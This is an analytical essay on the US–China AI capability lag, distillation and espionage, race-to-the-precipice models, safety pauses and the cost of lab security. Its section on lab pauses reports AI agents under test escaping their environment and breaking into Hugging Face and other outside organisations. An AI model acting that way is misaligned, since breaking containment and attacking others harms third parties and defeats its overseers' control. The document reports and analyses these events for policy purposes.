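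| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | The same index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Chinese and American models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

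The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. A difference in scores like this can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

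American labs are much closer to each other. By the scores in Epoch's table, six models, all from OpenAI or Google, held the top place in turn between August 2025 and April 2026. The median stay was about five weeks. GPT-5 stayed for about 15 weeks and Gemini 3.1 Pro for two. Time at the top differs from catch-up time, because a lab can replace its own model, as OpenAI did twice, and a rival can match a model without beating it. The margins were also often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

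### How the tests could mislead

Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If so, Epoch's figure should be closer to eight months. Private tests could overstate the gap, though, because the people who run them sometimes use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

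Labs also don't release everything they build. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, thinks the gap between China and America may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Chinese companies release many of their best systems publicly, so comparing release dates probably makes China look closer than it is. This matters for security because a thief would most want what a lab holds back.

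A model can match another's test scores before it is as useful. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Judged by economically valuable work, Chinese models have come much closer since early 2025, even though Epoch's index shows a fairly steady gap.

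All of these figures measure past lags. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time since the leader was at the follower's present level can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two match only if both keep improving as they have. AISI gives the same warning about its own results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it can't tell whether open-weight models will make the same jumps after the usual lag.

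### Two readings of a short lag

A lag can be short because rivals rediscover a lab's methods or because they copy them. Better protection could lengthen the lab's lead if rivals are copying, but secrecy would do little if they are rediscovering the methods on their own.

Rivals can copy a lab's work in several ways, and each calls for a different defence. They can read its published papers, which the lab can prevent only by not publishing. Security staff can try to stop spies, but they have much less control over researchers who change jobs, and a competitor can buy a model's answers without breaking in. The security budget therefore depends on which kinds of copying save rivals the most time.

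Chinese labs have researchers who could find methods independently. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan said their published work contains genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek developed and published a way to run models with less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources.

On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that labs with few chips can out-invent labs with many. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of a lab's computing power goes into experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. If Chinese labs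 are only about six months behind despite these disadvantages, something besides their own inventions is probably helping them.

### Publication, hiring and espionage

Published information helps other groups catch up a lot. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small group of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power.

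Even a lab that learned every method on the day of a release would have to train a model, which Epoch supposes might take three months. A lag of four to seven months then leaves one to four months to work out the methods. That is very little time to start from nothing, so rivals are probably working on the same ideas, or have heard about them, before the leader's model comes out.

MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A company with the leaders' complete recipes would need fewer experiments, so this is some evidence against wholesale theft of methods. But a company might also experiment heavily to adapt a stolen recipe to its own chips.

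Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that secrets often move between companies and countries with researchers who change jobs. She did not try to estimate how much time this saves (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Epoch points out that researchers move in both directions, leaving OpenAI for France's Mistral and leaving smaller labs and universities for the richest companies. Hiring probably does more to keep American labs close to each other than to help China, because most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

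The clearest proven case of espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026. Toner says he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an America First Policy Institute paper, that Ding boasted of knowing Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to replicate and improve it for China.

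The case shows that theft from AI companies happens, but it does little to explain why Chinese models are close to American ones. Much of what Ding took concerned Google's own AI chips. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to one Taiwanese company. Ding also took the files before the current generation of models existed.

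Two other thefts involved information closer to labs' methods. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs, and Toner thinks much of that data would help train advanced models. We can't tell from either theft how much time, if any, a rival saved.

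Mahmood thinks more campaigns are "no doubt" under way. He may be right, since intelligence services don't announce their successes. But his argument would apply whether China had stolen a great deal or almost nothing, so it can't help explain the size of the lag.

### How much distillation adds

Labs have documented distillation far better than espionage, because they can see their own customers' queries. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distillation on 12 February 2026, Anthropic followed on 23 February, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" on 23 April. 80,000 Hours reports a later claim by Anthropic that Alibaba had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, over nine times the total Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

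*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train a weaker one: have it write training examples, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning and train on that, have it remove errors from an existing dataset, or have it mark the weaker model's attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. Marking is especially useful when a correct answer is hard to recognise. For example, judging whether a program still works after someone has rewritten it in another language takes a very capable model.

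CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's original 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The estimate assumes long exchanges of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At about four bytes a token, the total is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, close to the size of a two-terabyte weights file at the upper end. By comparison, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1.

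Epoch also looked at smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. One with about a fifth of R1's active parameters scored 92.8% on a test of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on hard science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Copying a narrow skill was much easier than copying broad knowledge. Epoch's rough estimate is that distillation could cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

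The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave distillation a larger role. According to an 80,000 Hours episode, it estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The episode also cites researchers who think China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. Half of that is six and a half months, which matches the observed lag.

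The match is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst who subtracts the six-and-a-half-month lag measured by tests from the 13 months predicted from chip counts, and attributes the whole difference to distillation, assumes that published methods, espionage and Chinese inventions contributed nothing. An error in the chip count would also change the difference. 80,000 Hours itself describes smuggled chips and large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and both are hard to count.

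Several specialists think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's outputs give a new model a good start at reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of progress in Chinese labs. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so quickly. Lambert notes that a model usually learns to reason well across many settings through large-scale trial and error, which each lab has to run for itself.

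Anthropic itself credits Chinese labs' talent and their use of loopholes in export controls, as well as distillation. CNAS argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run expensive distillation campaigns if they didn't benefit. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a company would also pay for it if it saved only a month.

Chinese responses vary. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS takes as an admission. A commentary from Fudan University focuses instead on the American side, citing a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. It notes that this was not part of the forum's stated agenda. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs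 Distill*, a writer who had recently visited most of China's leading labs complained that an accusation against three companies had become an accusation against a whole country.

### Whether a steady lag points to copying

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood argues that a regular cycle, in which Chinese labs distil each new American model and release their own a few months later, explains this better than independent innovation does.

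But a constant lag can arise without any copying. Suppose America has k times as much computing power as China, and both multiply their effective computing power, which counts better methods as extra chips, by the same factor g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after a fixed time:

lag in years = log k ÷ log g

80,000 Hours puts k at about 16. If g is 13, chosen here to reproduce the estimate based on computing power alone, the lag is 13 months and stays there while k and g don't change. If distillation then has the same effect as four times as many chips, k falls from 16 to 4 and the lag shortens to 6.5 months. A constant lag is not evidence of copying, because the lag is constant with or without it.

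Epoch offers a similar explanation for the steady lag. It guesses, with little confidence, that the gap in capabilities has stayed roughly constant because the overall gap in computing power has not changed much. Its data on total computing budgets are too limited to show whether this is right.

Mahmood's better argument is that a seven-month gap is surprisingly small, because China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to rival the best American developers. That does suggest that Chinese labs are getting help. The help could include distillation, published research, hired staff and stolen documents, and the lag alone can't show how much each contributed.

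Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on tests of abstract puzzles, which is another possible clue. CNAS says distillation would produce this pattern, because scientific and technical skills may be easier to extract from another model's answers. But a company that spent its limited chips on commercially useful skills would produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

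### A third item in the budget

If distillation accounts for half the gap, a lab could secure its weights and secrets at the highest levels and still see rivals catch up about as quickly. It would need a separate budget for protecting its outputs.

CNAS lists four kinds of warning sign that a customer may be distilling a lab's model: suspicious questions, false identities, odd network locations and unusual patterns of use, such as thousands of accounts switching to a new model on the day it appears. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the lab closed. A lab can also hide its model's reasoning, slow down suspicious accounts or add misleading material to the answers they receive.

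Controls on outputs mostly affect a lab's sales, not its research. Toner warns that stricter checks would probably block legitimate customers too. Labs also sell through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises customers not to share their questions or the model's answers with the lab. To inspect that traffic, a lab would have to persuade the cloud company to weaken a promise that helps it attract customers.

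A lab can't do much to stop distillation alone, because a company it blocks can buy access to the next-best lab's model. In Epoch's scores from spring 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, or under three months of progress at 14 points a year. A Chinese company cut off by the leader could switch to a model at most that far behind. Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum makes more sense than separate defences, but it works only if every lab with a comparable model takes part.

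Controls also have to work early, because once one Chinese developer has built what it learned into an open-weight model, others can distil from that model freely. It would be a weaker teacher, but no American lab could stop them. The most reliable control is not to sell a model at all, but that means giving up the income from it. The lab still has to protect the weights and methods, which rivals have more reason to steal if they can't buy the model's answers.

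### Observations that would separate the readings

Labs could learn much of this from their own records. A lab could log when it discovered each method that it never published or used in a product, then watch for the same method in rivals' papers and models. Customers would be unlikely to uncover such a method by querying the lab's products, so its appearance elsewhere would point to rediscovery or a leak.

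The lab could then compare methods that only a few employees knew with methods that hundreds knew. If staff or spies are passing methods on, the widely known ones should reach rivals sooner, whereas the number of people who knew should make little difference if rivals are rediscovering them independently. Matching details would also point to a leak, since independent researchers are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary settings or repeat the same mistake. Such a log would also give the first real measurements of how long secrets last. Labs would have reason to keep the results private, though, because a list of methods that rivals lack would be valuable.

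Stricter output controls would test the claims about distillation. If the Institute for Progress is right, cutting Chinese labs off from model outputs completely should increase their lag from about six and a half months towards 13 months. If Beren is right, the lag should hardly change. Any effect would take at least one generation of models to appear, because labs would still have the outputs they had already collected.

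Claude Mythos offers a version of this test, to the extent that Anthropic restricts access to it. 80,000 Hours says observers expect China to have an equally good model within months. If a Chinese lab managed this without buying answers from Mythos, it would show that the lab didn't need the leader's model. It would not rule out distillation, because the lab might have learned from weaker American models.

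Changes in computing power should also help. American companies are building data centres much faster than Chinese companies are, and Epoch thinks this could widen the gap. In the calculation above, each doubling of America's advantage in chips adds a little over three months to China's lag. If that advantage doubles and the lag grows by about that much, computing power explains the lag well. If Chinese models stay a few months behind anyway, Mahmood's cycle of copying, faster Chinese progress on methods and large supplies of uncounted chips all become more plausible.

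CNAS describes the most direct test, which is to train the same Chinese model twice, once with another model's outputs in its training data and once without them. For a model near the frontier this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the Chinese developer's data nor its starting model. Smaller experiments are affordable, but they may not show what happens at full scale, especially now that distillers use American models to grade long programming tasks as well as to write examples.

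## How much safety work a short lead can pay for

The size of a lab's lead limits how long it can spend on safety work without being overtaken. If a theft brings a rival from three months behind to one, that time also shrinks from about three months to one. Many people who want to protect a lead want to use it for safety work.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thought that an American lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, and that a lead of one to two months would leave none. The measured American lead over China is about seven months, between those two cases, but the leading American lab is less than three months ahead of its domestic rivals.

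Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives an example of safety work that would take longer than a lead of that size. A lab finishes a very capable AI system and then needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. The lab might not be able to start earlier, because the controls may depend on details of the finished system. In a close race, any lab that did this work would lose the lead to a less careful one. Bostrom had the same worry about safety measures that make an AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

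### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

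A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the runner-up would still rather lose:

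s = Δ ÷ e

If the gap is larger than e, the leader takes complete precautions.

The model doesn't measure leads in calendar time. If complete precautions would delay a lab by 12 months, a 12-month lead is a gap of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for different leads under this assumption.

| Leader's lead over the runner-up | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 |
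|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 50% | None |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |

At an enmity of 1, the leader slows down by exactly the length of its lead. At an enmity of 0.5, it can slow down for longer because the runner-up also keeps some precautions. If a leak halves a six-month lead, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 50% at an enmity of 0.5.

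Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, and that each added precaution helps as much as the last, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the first month of testing caught most of the problems, a lab with a short lead would be much safer than the table suggests, and losing a few months would matter less.

On these assumptions, though, each lost month does the same damage whenever the lead is too short to cover all the precautions. A lab with a 24-month lead could lose a year and still take every precaution, while a lab with a three-month lead has no time to spare. A short catch-up time is therefore no reason to care less about losing a month. The formula can also represent the argument that better security encourages racing by making it worse to lose. If security doubled both the gap and the enmity, the safety level would stay the same.

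The leader's margin is its lead over the runner-up, so a theft by anyone further back may not affect it. Suppose the leading American lab is two months ahead of another American lab and eight months ahead of a Chinese one. China could steal enough to halve its gap to four months, and the leader would still have only two months to spare because of its domestic rival.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this result changes if enmity differs between labs. If the American runner-up has an enmity of only 0.2 towards the leader and the Chinese lab has an enmity of 1, the American runner-up would let the leader spend up to ten months on precautions, while the Chinese lab would allow only eight. If China halved its gap by theft, the leader would have four. So protecting a lab from Chinese theft gives it more time for precautions mainly when the American labs are on good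 enough terms not to race each other as hard.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make the race more dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and dropping precautions adds little to a team's chance of winning. When µ is low, a reckless team can beat a more skilled one. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

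| µ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | None | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | None | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When the teams know every team's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. At low enmity, however, disaster can be more likely when each team knows only its own capability. If enmity (e) and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% in that case and 67% when the teams know every team's capability.

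More teams also make a race with full information more dangerous. With e and µ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A theft that makes an outsider a serious competitor could therefore raise that chance even if the leader stayed ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, the odds that the state with the higher score wins are exp(m × d) to 1, where d is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If the scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring state wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

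When m is low, cutting corners hardly changes who wins, so neither state does much of it. Danger usually rises as m rises. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, letting both states see each other's capabilities is safer than keeping them private when m is below 6, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Above 6, it is more dangerous.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how public knowledge of a rival's position can affect the pace of a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed him. The United States built missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union four. Had the real numbers been public, the United States would have had less reason to hurry. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, was public evidence that the two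 countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and when people expect quick progress, and both conditions hold for AI at present. But several labs can sell similar models at a profit, which makes the commercial race less decisive than a race between states for military power.

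Labs need to treat the security of their methods separately from the security of information about their capabilities. A rival that steals methods narrows the gap with the leader, which makes the leader less careful. A rival that steals only test results learns how large the gap is, which could make the race safer or more dangerous.

### Where the arguments agree

Bostrom's paper on openness reaches a similar conclusion without equations. He argues that if labs publish their code and methods, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. At least one is then likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Publishing shrinks the gap between labs, as a leak does in the formal models.

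He adds a point about timing that the formal models leave out. If the AI that needs careful control is still far off, most of what a lab publishes today would have spread by then even if the lab had kept it secret, so secrecy now does little for the eventual safety margin. Short catch-up times strengthen this point, because a method that rivals will rediscover in six months can't lengthen a lead two years from now unless the lab uses it in the meantime to find something they won't rediscover. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets years before protecting weights, except for the few methods that rivals would take a long time to find.

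All of these conclusions assume that labs know how dangerous their AI is and choose their precautions accordingly. A lab that underestimates the danger will take too few precautions, whatever its lead. The formal models also fix each team's capability at the start, so no team can improve through research or theft.

In some other models of technology races, a larger lead does not always lower the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A theft that let it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology, as well as making the leader hurry.

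### How long labs have paused

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI said it stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and it said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

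Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month American lead over China, but about a quarter of a two-month lead over another American lab. The pauses probably shortened the labs' leads by less than two weeks, because the labs carried on with other work and both slowed down in the same summer. Bostrom's six months of control work is 13 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, and a lab that did it alone would lose any lead of the size Epoch AI measured between American labs.

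Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning is like that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader with no gap takes no precautions. But in the model the leader gives up caution gradually as its lead shrinks, whereas a lab that pauses only with a significant lead could go from pausing to not pausing because of a single theft. With the best American models so close together, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it would call significant. In the policy's defence, a lab that pauses without a lead may only let a less careful one go ahead. But the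 policy also lets a careless competitor remove Anthropic's reason to pause by keeping up.

### What safety rules cost

Some safety work takes much less time. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the testing would cost a lab about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future model. People who had worked at labs told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits.

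Alexander thought the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. On his figures, the safety rules would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times and shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considers whether his estimate might be off by a factor of ten and whether there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would make it 2.6 times as expensive. That would shorten the lead by five to ten months, which is most or all of the seven months that Epoch AI measures. He argues that selling advanced chips to China would do more damage, because it would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same arithmetic, those sales would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

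Some safety rules may even protect the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they secure the weights of models they have not released, and Alexander thinks safety advocates have done more than other political groups to promote such security.

His estimate is convincing for rules about testing and reporting, but it doesn't apply to a long delay. A lab that holds back its best system for six months while it works on controls loses six months, even if the work costs very little.

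### Whether labs would spend a longer lead on safety

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues built, a leader can use a large lead only to take precautions. A real lab could also use it to win customers or to start training the next model. Security can give a lab time to take precautions, but the lab still has to choose to take them.

Dario Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published in November 2026. He thinks that a leading lab has the most influence on other labs' safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his account of his own company, and the essay's opening argument gives no figure for how much lead it gave up.

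A lab can also get more out of a short lead by sharing what it learns about safety. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab has published them. Rivals that do so become safer without doing the research themselves, which matters because a lab can cause an accident without winning the race. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a lab that was still training its next model.

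Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risks during the race make the problem worse, because the loser's precautions then affect the outcome as well as the winner's, and each state leaves more of the safety work to the other. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nobody's capabilities choose a safety level up to 45% lower. Safety techniques that need few resources and that everyone can copy would help, because a state would give up less speed to use them.

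Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Bostrom also expected some controls to depend on the details of one system, so a rival with a different design might not be able to reuse them.

Strict secrecy can hinder this sharing. Bostrom suspected that labs fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, since tests give clearer feedback on capability, and that outsiders could correct the mistake. Outsiders need access to the system to do that, and a lab with compartments and codewords would have to arrange it deliberately.

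A leading country could also share some of its discoveries in exchange for a lagging country's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes. The pact needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can work only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. If the leader's secrets leaked, it would have less to offer.

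### Slowing down together

If all the labs slow down equally, none loses its place. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

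In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that labs keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check this. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. Amodei then wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

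He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the usual American lead over China, so no lab could safely take that much time alone. An agreement among American labs would let them stop worrying about each other, but their time for safety work would then be limited to the American lead over China.

Suppose American labs have a progress multiplier of 10, so that 30 months of ordinary progress takes them three months. If they agree to slow to a multiplier of 2, the same progress takes 15 months, giving them an extra year. A Chinese lab that is seven months behind, with a multiplier of 10, and doesn't slow down would finish in ten months, five months before them. To stay ahead, the American labs would have to finish in under ten months, so they could gain slightly less than seven months, the length of their lead.

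If a shortage of chips held the Chinese lab to a multiplier of 4, and it got no help from American models, it would need 14.5 months, and the American labs could take almost the whole extra year. Amodei accordingly wants export controls on chips, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Coordinated pacing without China makes security more valuable, because a theft would leave less time for every lab that had agreed to slow down.

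An agreement that included China would depend much less on any lead, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins." A US Treasury official told Axios that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, an easy interpretation to reach because Amodei insists on keeping the American lead.

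## Weighing months of lead saved against months of research lost

A lab that wants to use its lead for safety work can lose that lead to theft or to its own security rules, which slow its research. It can estimate both losses in months and compare them, although it will have to guess most of the numbers.

### What each level costs

The lowest security levels on RAND's scales slow researchers only slightly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only four measures that a lab at WSL1 would need to add to reach ISL1, including turning off macros, the small programs that run inside documents. The other ISL1 measures, such as multifactor login and encrypted disks, protect both weights and secrets. ISL2 adds simple measures such as careful disposal of old hardware, and most leading labs may already do much of this.

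Researchers would start to notice the security measures at ISL3. They could not plug in a USB drive, and software would control what they copy, paste and screenshot, and would flag unusual behaviour. They would also sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Defence contractors already work under similar rules, so a company can function with them.

At ISL4, lab staff would report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, so that a colleague covering for them might notice something odd. They could not use an AI coding assistant that runs on someone else's computers, though a lab that makes its own could run it in-house. At ISL5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the compartment rule would especially hurt AI research,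 because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The 20 experts consulted largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about any measure that would greatly reduce productivity. Both sides mostly accepted that stopping the best attackers required strong security and that it would be expensive, but they differed over whether the secrets were worth that expense. They also disagreed about shielded and soundproofed rooms, which people from the intelligence world mostly considered essential and some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted. Almost none of the experts were AI researchers, so they were not well placed to judge how much research would slow down, and RAND's report gives no percentage for the slowdown.

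Brundage thinks the main burden of security is slower research, ahead of spending on staff and equipment. Limiting who can see a research problem leaves fewer people to help solve it. He also expects the burden to shrink with practice. Single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, made companies more secure and saved their staff trouble.

Labs publish little about what they spend on security. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team two years earlier, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people and would soon double. He guessed that level 5 security would take about a third of a lab's budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A 2025 review of labs' safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found only a vague estimate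 from Anthropic of the resources its security would need.

Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, has proposed a national programme to make level 5 possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at that level would cost tens of billions of dollars. This figure seems to cover whole data centres, so the extra cost of securing them is probably smaller. Scott Alexander expected training a future model to cost $25 billion, which is the same order of magnitude as Nevo's estimate.

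### A test in months

Suppose a security measure lowers the probability that a rival steals something from p₀ to p₁ over some period. A theft would cost the lab m months of lead. The measure slows research by a fraction s and stays in force for T months. Leaving money aside, the measure pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × m > s × T

A security measure extends a lab's lead only if the months of lead it saves on average exceed the months it uses up by slowing research. A lab that works at 90% of its normal speed for 12 months does 10.8 months of research, so it loses 1.2 months to every rival that kept working at full speed.

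The table applies this over a 12-month period, first to a lab with a six-month lead and then to one with a two-month lead. All the inputs are assumptions. Aschenbrenner suggested the 10% slowdown for secrets, and the rest only illustrate the calculation. In the two-month case, the lab loses a third as many months to a theft because its lead is a third as long.

| What the lab protects | Its lead | A theft costs | Fall in theft probability | Lead saved | Slowdown | Lead lost |
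|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 6 months | 2 months | 90% to 40% | 1.0 month | 10% | 1.2 months |
| Weights | 6 months | 5 months | 50% to 20% | 1.5 months | 2% | 0.24 months |
| Secrets | 2 months | 0.67 months | 90% to 40% | 0.33 months | 10% | 1.2 months |
| Weights | 2 months | 1.67 months | 50% to 20% | 0.5 months | 2% | 0.24 months |

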